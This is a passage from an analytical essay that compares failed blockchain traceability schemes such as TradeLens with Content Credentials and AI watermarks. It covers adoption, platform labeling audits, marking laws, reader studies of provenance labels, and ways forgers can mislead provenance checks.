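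The costs and benefits also fell on different companies:

| Party | What it contributed | What it could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean carriers | Shipment data, a link to their own systems, sometimes a validator | Less office work and fewer empty containers to move, on a rival's platform |
| Exporters and importers | A fee | One view of their containers across several carriers |
| Freight forwarders, who arrange transport for exporters | Data about their clients | Little, and a risk that carriers would deal with the clients directly |
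| Ports and terminals | Records of arrivals, departures and loading | Earlier notice of what was coming |
| Customs offices | A link to their systems and acceptance of digital documents | Earlier and better data for choosing what to inspect |

*The closure of TradeLens*, in the Port of Barcelona's online magazine PierNext, collects views from people who dealt with the platform. Javier Gallardo, who ran the port's own data exchange, said that customers wanted traceability but wouldn't pay as much extra as TradeLens proposed. He also asked why a terminal should supply data without similar compensation, and thought that more traditional technology might have done the same job for less. Andrés Garrido, the head of a blockchain start-up, said that forwarders had suspected from the start that Maersk wanted to cut them out. Both men ran services in the same business, so they weren't neutral, but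 their complaints are consistent with each other and with the low number of documents.

According to Jovanovic and colleagues, several customs authorities also still wanted paper originals with stamps and signatures, and many governments were wary of sharing data through a global platform. Exporters shipping to countries where customs wanted originals had to prepare the paper anyway, so the digital copy was extra work. The law often favored paper too. English law, which governs many shipping contracts, gave electronic bills of lading the same standing as paper ones only in September 2023, about six months after TradeLens went offline.

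Najati (2025), in *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, interviewed 12 experts after TradeLens closed. They blamed weak commitment from the industry, unclear governance, technical complexity, poor connections to companies' existing systems, and the business model. Najati attributes part of the trouble to TradeLens selling access to data, and contrasts it with the Global Shipping Business Network, a consortium that shares data without a direct profit motive. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but Hapag-Lloyd backed both platforms, so distrust of Maersk can't have been decisive for every carrier. The interviewees also already knew that TradeLens had failed, which can make any earlier problem look like a cause.

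Commercial incentives probably mattered most. Maersk earned record profits in 2022 and could have afforded to keep TradeLens running, as De Beers has done with Tracr. But De Beers's records help it charge more for its own diamonds, while much of the benefit of TradeLens would have gone to Maersk's competitors and their customers. Maersk had less reason to fund the platform once it had made it neutral enough for rivals to join.

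### What network fit explains

In *The Struggle is Real*, Sternberg, Hofmann and Röck (2020) studied in depth how companies in one supply chain approached blockchain adoption. They found that the benefits of tracking depend on a critical mass of companies, and that the companies influence each other's decisions. A trucking firm and an exporter may each wait for the other to join, and the project can stall even if both like the idea. One case can't show how often this happens, but TradeLens had the same difficulty with carriers in 2018.

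Prockl and colleagues argue that what was missing was network fit. Even if a technology suits the task, companies will stay out if joining weakens their position relative to whoever runs the network. In TradeLens's first form, Maersk both provided the service and competed with its users, so rivals would have given up some independence by joining. The remedy was to make the big carriers more equal. But the researchers add that a group of perfectly equal companies may never start anything, because none has a reason to go first. They conclude that a network needs a dominant founder who later steps back.

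Their other case was Provenance Proof, a ledger for colored gemstones that the Swiss laboratory Gübelin Gem Lab set up with Everledger. By July 2021 it held records of 500,000 stones. The researchers presented both projects as successes in January 2022, but Maersk announced the end of TradeLens that November, and Everledger ran out of money the following year. Their paper did include warning signs, noting that Provenance Proof depended on Everledger's technology and that TradeLens's business value was "yet to be proven" because connecting each company's systems would take years. Network fit helps explain who joined, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay.

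### Content Credentials ask less of each company

A company can add Content Credentials to its pictures without joining C2PA or showing its customer list to a competitor, because C2PA publishes the standard openly. Concern about sharing customer lists caused TradeLens's first approach to the carriers to fail. Because the standard is open, a company can also start alone. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs the video of its daily news program whether or not other broadcasters do.

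The benefit still depends on others, because a credential has to survive every step between the photographer and the reader. For a news photo, there are roughly five:

1. The camera signs the picture.
2. The editing program keeps the history and adds its own changes.
3. The newsroom's content system stores the file without deleting the manifest.
4. The website's delivery network passes on a signed copy in each size.
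5. The platform keeps the credential and shows it.

If each of the five steps works 70% of the time, about 17% of pictures arrive with their credentials intact. Making one step perfect raises this only to 24%. For half of all pictures to arrive intact, each step has to work about 87% of the time, and for nine out of ten, about 98%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which isn't quite true. A newsroom that cares about credentials will probably repair its editing, storage and delivery together, so a few publishers may get almost everything through while most get nothing through.

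Broadcasters have an even longer chain, as Kodera (2026) describes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese column about a media provenance conference in Tokyo that October. Sony's first camcorder with Content Credentials came out in 2025, and Adobe's Premiere supports them, but the specialist programs that newsrooms use to edit video do not. Broadcasters also need support in their archives, video servers and encoders. One task Kodera lists for them is to measure what share of credentials survives their own workflow. Few organizations seem to have published such a figure, and 70% is only an illustration.

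When an AI company makes and signs a picture itself, the credential may have to pass through only two steps, one at the company and one at the platform. If 70% of credentials got through each step, 49% would reach viewers, which is probably one reason why credentials have spread faster on AI output than on news photographs.

### What platforms do with a marked file

Several groups have tested the platforms by posting AI-made files and checking which ones got a label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a November paper on labeling, cites a recent audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) appears to report the same audit and describes its procedure. The researchers made images and videos with tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Runway, and recorded which signals each file contained. They uploaded the files to the platforms, waited 24 hours, noted any labels,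 then downloaded and deleted the posts.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run two similar audits and a test of AI companies' own detectors. Reuters tested Meta's detector in July 2026, according to *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026).

| Date | Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | Uploads with standard AI signals on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% got a label |
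| August 2026 | Indicator | Detectors from 13 companies | Found six, fooled five of them |
| July 2026 | Reuters | Meta's detector on cropped pictures from Meta's own generator | Missed more than half |
| March 2026 | Indicator | Over 200 AI images and videos on five platforms | From 14% labeled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 516 posts on the same five platforms | 33% labeled |

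The tests used different files and platforms, so the rise from 33% to 61% doesn't measure progress. Indicator's two audits are easier to compare, and every platform except Instagram improved between them. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that platforms had labeled only 33% of posts that experts had identified as deepfakes on sensitive subjects. People who want to deceive are less likely to use a tool that leaves signals, so this lower figure is probably closer to the rate for the cases that matter.

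IPTC traced the March results to differences in how companies wrote the labels and how platforms read them. OpenAI and Google put the statement "made by AI" in a C2PA manifest, but they used different versions of the standard. Meta put the same statement in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary metadata, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both, but it couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. Each platform therefore recognized the marks of two of the three companies, which fits their tie at 67%. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata. IPTC recommends that companies write the statement in both places, which would avoid most of these failures.

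These are small engineering jobs for companies of this size. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms used C2PA data internally without showing it to users.

Platforms have some reason to be careful about labels, because a detector can be wrong and a photographer whose real picture gets an AI label may have no remedy. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' rules, found nine that say they look for credentials or watermarks, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a wrong label. In December 2026, Meta said that it would limit recommendations of realistic AI images, video and audio whose creators don't disclose them, and that creators could appeal incorrect detections, according to Puri (2026)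 in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*. The threat of losing reach may do more for disclosure than a request would. X began testing automatic AI labels in November, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

These audits measure how well platforms label AI output. None of them followed a real news photo from the camera to a reader's screen, so they provide little evidence about how many authentic photographs keep their provenance records.

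### Who had taken it up by late 2026

Many large companies use Content Credentials. In its July 2026 guide for publishers, IPTC names OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft among the companies that add them to AI output. Canon, Sony, Leica and Nikon have sold cameras that can sign images, though Leica's and Nikon's use older versions of the standard. Samsung marks AI edits on its Galaxy S25 phones, and YouTube uses the credentials to label videos recorded with a camera. IPTC considers most of the technical work complete and adoption the next task. Live video is an exception, as companies had demonstrated signed streams but no one was using them in regular broadcasts yet.

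TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee that month. C2PA (2026) says the platform has labeled over three billion items as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that users add themselves, so it doesn't show how many of the labels came from Content Credentials.

In Japan, however, the company Uravation found C2PA data in only 5.8% of the images across 31,734 checks made with its AI image checker, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026). About 87% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People tend to check pictures they find suspicious, so this isn't a fair sample of the internet. The data were useful where they existed, since the tool's visual analysis gave a high score for likely AI generation to only 39.9% of the images with a record of it.

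SynthID has spread in a way TradeLens never did, with direct competitors such as OpenAI now using Google's mark. The dataset in *Drowning in AI Slop* includes a picture from the AI company Runway that also carried the mark. When Apple presented iOS 27, its camera software chief John McCormack said any generative content from Apple would carry SynthID, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27*.

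OpenAI and Apple had less to fear from Google than the carriers had from Maersk, because adding a watermark doesn't require a company to hand over its customers' records. A shared mark also gives validators one less system to query. Laws requiring marking were coming too, and a company facing a deadline may prefer a watermark that already works.

### What it costs and whom it depends on

A publisher pays hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year for a certificate to sign its identity assertions, according to IPTC. Most of the total cost comes from connecting the signing tools to the newsroom's existing systems. IPTC lists seven commercial products that publishers can connect, but it knows of only one, from Trufo, with built-in support for the method it recommends. Storing manifests so that they can be recovered by watermark costs extra, and all the systems IPTC considers suitable for this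 are commercial.

Like the terminals on TradeLens, the publisher pays to supply the data, while much of the benefit goes to platforms, which can label content automatically and make fewer moderation decisions. If the platform strips or hides the manifest, the publisher gets almost nothing for its money. Large broadcasters may accept that as an investment, but a local paper with three photographers has little reason to unless its cameras and publishing software attach the credentials automatically.

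A small group also controls C2PA. Its steering committee has 11 members, including TikTok, and only the BBC is mainly a news organization. C2PA decides which products and certificate authorities qualify, so these members set the terms for every small newspaper and camera maker that wants its signature accepted. A seat on the committee doesn't guarantee that a member will use the standard. Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI website.

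An open standard is safer than TradeLens in one respect, because no operator can switch it off. If Adobe stopped supporting it, anyone could still check a signature with the published rules and free code. Somebody would have to keep the trust lists current, but other members could do that. SynthID for images is more like TradeLens, because detection depends on software and keys that Google controls. If Google withdrew them, billions of marks could become unreadable.

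### The duty that the blockchain schemes lacked

Hardly anyone had a legal duty to use TradeLens, Food Trust or Civil, and customs rules even pushed exporters towards paper. The law increasingly supports Content Credentials and watermarks, at least for AI output.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake has to disclose it, with some allowance for art and satire. The rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave companies with systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which, according to IPTC,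 recommends using a watermark together with C2PA data.

Text is the hardest part. Anthropic started watermarking text in August 2026, but a watermark is of little use to a teacher or editor who can't check for it. Byrne (2026) reported on December 2 in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were having trouble letting people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarks at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

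California's AI Transparency Act goes further along the chain. It doesn't cover text, but it places duties on three groups of companies in turn:

- Since August 2, 2026, AI companies with more than a million monthly users have had to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. They also have to offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool.
- From January 1, 2027, large platforms have to look for provenance data in what people post, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it.
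- From January 1, 2028, makers of cameras and phones have to give buyers of new models the option of adding provenance data to what they capture.

China has had broader rules since September 1, 2025. AI services there have to add hidden metadata that identifies the provider, and in many cases a visible label as well. Platforms have to check uploads and tell users that a post is AI-generated if they find metadata, possibly AI-generated if the person who posted it says it is, and suspected of being AI-generated if they find only signs of AI. Other places have narrower rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI disclosure label* that some advertisements now need an AI label in India and New York, as well as in China and the EU.

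The California law shows which parts of the chain a government can easily regulate. Suppose its rules raise the success rates of the camera and the platform from 70% to 95% each, while the three steps between them stay at 70%. The share of news photos that arrive with credentials would rise from 17% to 31%. For AI pictures that need only the generator and the platform, the same improvement would raise the share from 49% to 90%. The estimate for photos is generous because the 2028 rule requires only that cameras offer credentials as an option, which owners may leave off.

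### Trust or only compliance

Before these laws took effect, the main argument for them was that promises hadn't worked. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California act, told Indicator that its March audit showed that companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". A legal duty also solves the problem Sternberg and colleagues describe, since companies all have the same deadline and no longer have to wait for each other.

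Wide compliance would also make a missing label more informative. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, 300 of them made by AI, and every AI picture carries a signal when uploaded. If the platform labels 61% of the AI pictures, 117 of the 817 unlabeled pictures are AI-made, or about 14%. If it labels 95%, only 15 of the 715 unlabeled pictures are, or about 2%. A reader could then reasonably treat an unlabeled picture as probably not made by AI.

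But those last 15 would not be a random selection, because a company can be fined for leaving out a mark, while somebody who runs an open-weight model at home or uses a service abroad is much harder to fine. As more ordinary AI pictures get labels, a growing share of the unlabeled ones will come from people who avoided labels on purpose, and readers will be more inclined to believe those pictures. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computing and society at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned after the March audit that incomplete labeling may affect online trust in unexpected ways.

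Companies can also obey a marking law without helping readers much. A hidden signal counts as a mark even if few people ever look for it, but most of the benefit depends on detection tools and labels that the public can see. California's rule for platforms may therefore matter most, because it requires them to show what they find. Its effect will depend on how they display the information, since a platform could put it several taps away.

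A legal duty to label content also weakens one reason to trust the companies that comply. A newspaper that signs its photographs today does so by choice and at its own expense, which is some evidence that it is willing to answer for them. An AI company that marks its output to avoid a fine shows only that it obeys the law. This matters little for AI labels, because the reader needs to know what made the picture, not whether the company is honest. It matters more for news photographs, where the reader has to decide whether to believe the photographer.

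## What readers and buyers understood

A record can change people's beliefs only if they look at it. Most blockchain food schemes relied on shoppers to notice a QR code on the pack and scan it in the supermarket.

### How many people scanned

Shoppers rarely scan food codes unless prompted, according to BakeryandSnacks' *QR codes on-pack* (2026), which cites a review that found engagement below 25% across food categories. American food companies considered using codes to disclose genetically modified ingredients, but Genetic Literacy Project's *Many shoppers won’t use QR codes to access GMO food label information* (2019) describes a study in which few shoppers used them. FoodNavigator-USA's *Scanning QR codes ‘takes too much time’* (2017) covers a survey in which people who didn't expect to scan codes mostly said they "don't really care" or it would "take too much time".

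Few operators of blockchain schemes seem to have published scan counts, so the figures for ordinary codes are the closest guide. The FoodNavigator-USA survey also found that shoppers wanted to know more about whether food was Fairtrade, organic, free-range or free of added hormones. Those facts depend on what happens on the farm, and a ledger can only record what the farmer or inspector reports.

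### What a blockchain label was worth

Tran, De Steur and colleagues, in *Consumers’ valuation of blockchain-based food traceability* (2024), ran an online experiment with 715 Greek buyers of feta. Each person made eight choices between two 400-gram packs, priced from €5 to €6, and could also refuse both. The packs differed in price and in what was on the label. From the choices, the researchers calculated how much extra people would pay for each feature:

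- €0.77 for the EU's protected-origin logo
- €0.76 for a QR code leading to the farms and production dates behind that pack
- €0.56 for a QR code leading to general information about the company
- €0.26 for a claim that a blockchain stored the production data

The blockchain claim on feta was worth about 5% of the price, less than half as much as a code that opened a company profile. Only 12% of the participants were familiar with the use of blockchain to trace food. The claim also promised that nobody could change or delete the data, but the main worry with feta is the milk used to make it. By law, feta must be made only from sheep's and goat's milk, but one study found cow's milk in 14 of 34 samples from the Greek region of Thessaly.

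Before making their choices, participants could scan a code for details about the cheese, and 74% did. That is far above the rates for real food packaging, probably because they were offered the code during a survey. Those who scanned read for half a minute or less on average, and those who read longer were not willing to pay more.

*Do the Pigs Really Get Out?* (Peschel, Grunert and Tsalis, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 3,028 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Participants chose between packs of pork chops or chicken breasts that differed in price, breed, feed, space and access to the outdoors. Half first read an introduction to blockchain and a statement that the technology had verified all these features.

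The claim had two effects, and both depended on how well people thought they understood blockchain:

- Among people who rated their understanding highly, the claim made outdoor access count for more.
- Among people who rated it low, the claim made a high price less of a deterrent. At the highest levels of understanding, people reacted to prices almost exactly as if they had never seen the claim.

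Peschel and colleagues explain the price effect as a vague sense of added value, like the one a nutrition logo can give people who never read it. They consider the effect on outdoor access more reasoned, since people who understand the technology have grounds to believe the label. That seems too generous, because a blockchain can't verify that a pig went outside. The statement participants read was wrong on this point, so those who gave outdoor access more weight had mainly learned to trust the claim. Participants who read the introduction also rated their understanding no higher than those who didn't.

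An official inspector has some way to check a product. *Consumer valuation of blockchain traceability for beef in the United States* (Shew, Snell and colleagues, 2022) found that American buyers valued certification by the US Department of Agriculture above blockchain tracing. Peschel and colleagues cite an experiment in which a blockchain claim made craft beer more attractive but reduced the value of its protected-origin label. However, *Toward an integration of blockchain technology in the food supply chain* (2023) reports that blockchain increased consumers' trust when the food was local.

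This evidence suggests that the label had modest value as marketing. But nobody paid for anything in the Greek or six-country experiments, and people tend to overstate what they would pay. Modica (2026) notes in *Blockchain and Food Trust* that researchers still know little about actual consumer attitudes in mature food economies.

### The New York Times asks 34 readers

The New York Times studied readers more closely than most of the food schemes studied shoppers. Its research team began the News Provenance Project with IBM in mid-2019. The team's main hypothesis was that people would judge news photos better if they could see the caption details a photo loses when it leaves the publisher's site, according to its account excerpted in beSpacific's *Can Publishers Use Metadata to Regain the Public’s Trust in Visual Journalism?*

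IBM's engineers loaded photo details from two publishers onto Hyperledger Fabric, the software Walmart had used to trace mangoes, and built a mock social media feed on top of it. In one example, a user shares a picture of a fire and says the world is watching it burn in real time. A panel with the picture gives the original caption and location and shows that the photo is seven years old. Another click shows the photo's history across publications.

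Nieman Lab's *Here’s how The New York Times tested blockchain* (2020) describes three rounds of research. The team interviewed 15 people about how they judged news photos, tried several designs on seven people, and tried a single design on 12. It found the following:

- Participants accepted almost any picture at first glance. When they doubted one, they were usually reacting to a slanted caption or headline and did not suspect that someone had altered the photo.
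- A checkmark was not enough to make them confident in a picture.
- They preferred the word "sourced" to "verified", because "verified" asked them to rely on somebody else's endorsement.
- Several pictures of an event did more to convince them that it had happened than the edit history of one picture.
- If a publisher attached a provenance signal to wrong information, as can happen with breaking news, a reader might not trust the signal again.

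The preference for several pictures seems sensible, because other photos of the same fire are evidence about the fire itself and not just about how a file was edited. Readers were also more interested in other headlines and links about the event than in the photo's history, because they wanted to follow the story rather than catch a fake.

Ivancsics and Ghosh, two graduate students who worked on the project, report that readers became confused or distrustful when they learned that a "blockchain network" had authenticated a photo's details. Some associated the technology with gambling and dark money. The team stopped using the word "blockchain". The European meat buyers had reacted better, but they had just read an introduction to the technology, which hurried news readers don't get.

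The project had only 34 participants, so it can't show how common these reactions are, but the researchers did learn why people reacted as they did. Marc Lavallee, who ran the Times's research team, concluded that a perfect technical solution wouldn't work "if it doesn't actually matter to people". The Times then built another prototype with Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, according to the initiative's *New York Times R&D Team Launches a Pragmatic Use Case*.

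### A label that raised trust

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger test of Content Credentials, a survey of 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in the fall of 2024. Each person saw previews of six news articles, three from a widely trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. In the UK these were BBC News and The Sun. Some previews had no label, and the others had one of three kinds of label under the picture.

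After each set of three, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they could tell about the pictures, how fair, accurate and unbiased the pictures seemed, and how much they trusted information from the outlet. The table shows the average rating without a label and how much each label added.

| Label | Clarity about the picture | Credibility of the picture | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
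| None | 3.12 | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel with verification and edit details | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The trusted outlets scored about one point higher than the less trusted ones, so the effect of the full panel was roughly half that gap. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels. Age, gender and political views made no significant difference. A logo on its own had little effect, and in the US it had no effect on trust. That matters because readers on LinkedIn see only a logo at first.

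The large gain in clarity is almost automatic, because the label gave the date and participants rated, among other things, whether it was clear when the picture was made. The gain in trust is more interesting, and the sample's size and quality leave little reason to doubt it. But the study doesn't show that people judged the news any better.

The researchers used only ordinary news and stock pictures and left out AI-generated ones, so participants who became more trusting were never wrong to do so. When the researchers couldn't find details about a picture, they made some up for its label, and they used the same placeholder text about edits throughout. Participants still trusted the outlets more, so the gain came from seeing an outlet disclose information, whether or not it was accurate. A forger's label would presumably earn some of the same trust.

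Suppose that without labels, people believe 60% of real pictures and 30% of fakes. If a label raises both figures by ten points, people trust pictures more but are no better at telling real ones from fakes. Their judgment improves only if the label raises belief in real pictures more than belief in fakes. To measure that, researchers would have to include fakes, some of them labeled.

The BBC's trials are known for finding that 83% of participants trusted the content more with credentials and 96% found the credentials useful. BBC R&D's *Does provenance build trust?* reports that these figures come from a trial of 1,200 people who had chosen to take part, and that the effect on trust across BBC R&D's research was mainly neutral.

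### When labels change accuracy

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, reports how 595 people in the US and UK responded to social media posts, some with deceptive pictures. Provenance information often made participants doubt the deceptive posts, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images into one. This is the best evidence that credentials can improve judgment.

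The researchers also showed participants incomplete or invalid credentials. Some participants then stopped believing honest pictures because they mistook a flaw in the record for a flaw in the picture. Real systems regularly produce such flaws. An honest picture can fail a check because a certificate has expired, or pass in one validator and fail in another.

In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (2025), Forstner, Lysova and colleagues tested what people thought a label meant. They gave 202 people in the UK and US a news site with either no labels, a simplified C2PA label, or a new label, in color or black and white, that gave the picture's information a letter grade. The labels described only the picture, but 44% of those who saw one thought it rated the article. Trust in the articles rose significantly, while trust in the pictures did not.

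The true rate of misunderstanding may be higher than 44%. The researchers also counted participants as correct if they thought the label described how much of a picture was real or fake, which a credential can't show. Depending on the label, only 2% to 6% of participants clicked for an explanation. People who saw the C2PA label often overestimated how well they understood it.

Labels that announce AI can also make people doubt true content. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had written the whole story without human help.

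An AI label can't serve as a warning that content is false. If a newspaper uses AI to illustrate an accurate article about flood insurance, labeling the illustration as AI-generated may still lead some readers to doubt the article.

Labels on some items also change how people see the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when they put warnings on some false headlines, participants rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than did a group that saw no warnings. They called this the implied truth effect, because people seemed to assume that a headline without a warning had passed a check. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, since participants could then see that an unmarked headline might not have been checked.

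These participants judged headlines, so the effect may be different for pictures. If it carries over, a feed that labels 61% of AI pictures makes the other 39% more believable. Showing credentials on real photos might reduce this effect, as the "verified" marks did, but very few photos have credentials so far.

### The padlock

The Times team wanted an icon that people would recognize everywhere, and Ivancsics and Ghosh cite the padlock in the browser's address bar as the model. But people misread the padlock even though it was one of the most familiar security symbols.

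The browser padlock meant the connection was encrypted and the site held a certificate for its web address. Many people thought it meant the site was safe. In a study that Google described in 2021, only 11% of participants correctly identified its meaning. Criminals could get certificates for their own addresses as easily as anybody else, and by the end of 2019 about three-quarters of phishing sites had a padlock, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group. In 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon that looks like a settings control.

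Readers can mistake a valid content credential for proof that a picture is genuine, just as they can mistake a browser's padlock for proof that a website is honest. A phisher can get a padlock for a fake site, and a forger can get a credential by exporting a picture from an approved editing program.

Browsers also tried showing who was behind a site. For an extra fee, a company could get a certificate that put its legal name in green beside the padlock, much as a publisher's identity assertion does for a photo. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, unrelated to the payments company Stripe, and obtained a genuine certificate in that name. Google's researchers later hid company names from some Chrome users and found that they behaved much the same without them. Chrome moved the names out of the address bar in 2019.

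A publisher's name on a photo could still be useful, since readers know the BBC much better than the legal name of an online shop. But people mostly didn't notice when the name on a website was missing, so a photo without its usual credential may not worry them either.

### What a missing credential means

IPTC expects people to grow more suspicious of content without provenance information, and hopes that one day a picture's lack of credentials will be "signal enough" that it might not be trustworthy. How useful that signal is depends on how many real photos have credentials.

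Suppose a collection has 1,000 real photos and 1,000 fakes. If 5% of the real photos have a credential that presents them as genuine, and 0.5% of the fakes have one that misrepresents them, then 950 real photos and 995 fakes have no credential. A photo without one has a 51% chance of being fake (995 out of 1,945), barely more than the 50% chance for any photo in the collection. If 90% of the real photos have credentials, only 100 lack one, and the chance that a photo without a credential is fake rises to 91% (995 out of 1,095).

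| Real photos with a credential | Chance that a picture without one is fake | Chance that a picture with one is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 1% |
| 90% | 91% | 0.6% |

When adoption is low, the presence of a credential is far more informative than its absence. The first row is probably closest to the present, because a Japanese checking service found C2PA data in 5.8% of the images people submitted.

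The calculation assumes that half of all pictures are fake, which is too pessimistic for most feeds. If only 5% are fake and 90% of real photos have credentials, then out of 1,000 pictures, 95 real photos and about 50 fakes would have none. A reader who had learned to distrust every picture without a credential would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of them.

Adoption also varies by source. If a news agency signs everything it publishes, a picture that bears its name but has no credential is suspicious, unless a platform has stripped the credential. For bystanders' phone videos, adoption will stay low for years. Knowing that a particular agency always signs is more useful to a reader than a general suspicion of unsigned files.

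Browser makers faced the same problem and waited. Chrome began marking every unencrypted site as "Not secure" in July 2018, when more than two-thirds of its traffic on Windows and Android was already encrypted. Several years earlier, the warning would have appeared on most of the web, and people would probably have learned to ignore it.

### Reversal attacks

A label can also be technically right and still mislead. The first reversal attack that Young and colleagues describe makes a real photo look synthetic in this way, without any hacking:

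1. An attacker takes a genuine news photo, for instance of police beating a protester.
2. They open it in an AI image editor and erase something that doesn't matter, such as a scrap of litter.
3. The editor does what it should. It adds a watermark and signs a manifest stating that someone used AI to change part of the picture.
4. The attacker posts the new version, and a simple checking tool finds the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified.

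People who want to dismiss the beating can now cite a neutral-looking tool. The thumbnail and marked edit area that Young and colleagues recommend would show viewers that the edit removed only some litter, provided the platform keeps the manifest and displays those details. If the platform strips the manifest, the watermark is likely to survive alone and mislead viewers.

Similar mistakes happen without an attacker. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was labeling real photos "Made with AI" after minor retouching. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, suspected that a cropping tool had triggered the label on one of his. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically, so the owner may not know AI was used.

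An attacker can also do the reverse by stripping an AI picture's manifest and watermark, taking a screenshot, and signing it with a stolen certificate and a statement that a camera took it. A checking tool will catch this only if somebody has reported the theft and the tool looks for revoked certificates, which many don't. In a third example, the attacker changes the date in a photo's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster seems to be happening today. A tool that displays only signed information would not show the false date.

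### Whether to hide weak signals

Partly because of such attacks, Young and colleagues advise makers of public tools to consider showing only results backed by an exact hash. Less certain signals would go to investigators and others, such as journalists, who use them as one part of a longer inquiry.

The experiments give this advice some support. If 44% of people think a label on a picture is a rating of the article and at most 6% click for an explanation, few will understand "watermark detected, manifest not recovered, fingerprint match possible". Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and a watermark detector flags 90 of them. If 5% of the 900 real photos have had a small AI edit that left a watermark, it also flags those 45. One in three flagged pictures is then a real photo, and labelling it "AI-generated" would be false.

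The case against hiding weak signals is also strong, because a platform would often be withholding evidence that a picture is synthetic. If the implied truth effect applies to pictures, people may assume that an unlabeled fake has passed a check. The advice also lets companies decide who is expert enough to see the evidence, though a local reporter or a careful citizen may be as able to weigh a partial match as the employee who answers requests for forensic access.

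Young and colleagues accept part of this. They describe a trade-off between showing less content that is highly reliable and showing more content that is less reliable, and they expect the balance to shift as credentials spread. Once people grow suspicious of pictures without provenance, tools may need to show users that they can't establish where a picture came from.

A compromise would be to show the weak evidence without a verdict. "Someone used an AI tool on this picture; we can't tell how much it changed" would be accurate for both the 45 edited photos and the 90 AI pictures. Readers might still take it as an accusation, as they did with AI labels on true headlines.

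### Designing the label

Label designers have little agreed guidance. Project Reynir (2025), a Norwegian group of newsrooms, technology companies and researchers, reports that news organizations have no consensus on how to display C2PA data, how much to show at each stage, or whether to use the official icon. It proposes its own version of the icon for Norwegian newsrooms, with a second layer of information on the publisher's site. Platforms display the data in very different ways, so Young and colleagues want C2PA to promote common standards based on research. Microsoft's *Project Provenance* describes people's understanding of these signals as underexplored.

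Trattner and colleagues found that details helped much more than a logo, and Forstner and colleagues found that hardly anyone clicks to see them. The most useful facts, probably the date, the place and the publisher's name, should therefore appear under the picture without a click. In the example of the burning forest, the date alone would have corrected the false claim. For a photo of a flooded street, "Flood in Ashford, June 3, published by the Ashford Courier" gives a reader more information than a "cr" pin, though it takes up space that a social media company might prefer to use for something else.

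A label's wording should say what somebody did rather than give a grade. Participants found the letter grades in Forstner and colleagues' study easier to understand than the C2PA label, but the study showed only pictures graded "A", and people can easily read an "A" beside a picture as "true". The Times's readers had good reason to prefer "sourced" to "verified". Partnership on AI's *It matters how platforms label manipulated media* says that a label competes with the likes and shares around it, and suggests that platforms make those less prominent so that people think about the content.

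Designers won't know how well these labels help people judge pictures until someone tests them on pictures that are real, fake, wrongly labeled and unlabeled, and counts how often people judge correctly. A proposal on FORRT, a site for replication research, would repeat Trattner and colleagues' experiment and measure whether people understand the labels and whether they trust the picture or only the outlet. It leaves forged and defective labels to a separate module, though a deceiver would use these.

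## Privacy and the people left without credentials

Studies of labels measure how provenance records affect readers, but the records also affect the people who make them. A record detailed enough to convince a stranger usually includes something its maker would rather keep private.

### What rivals could see

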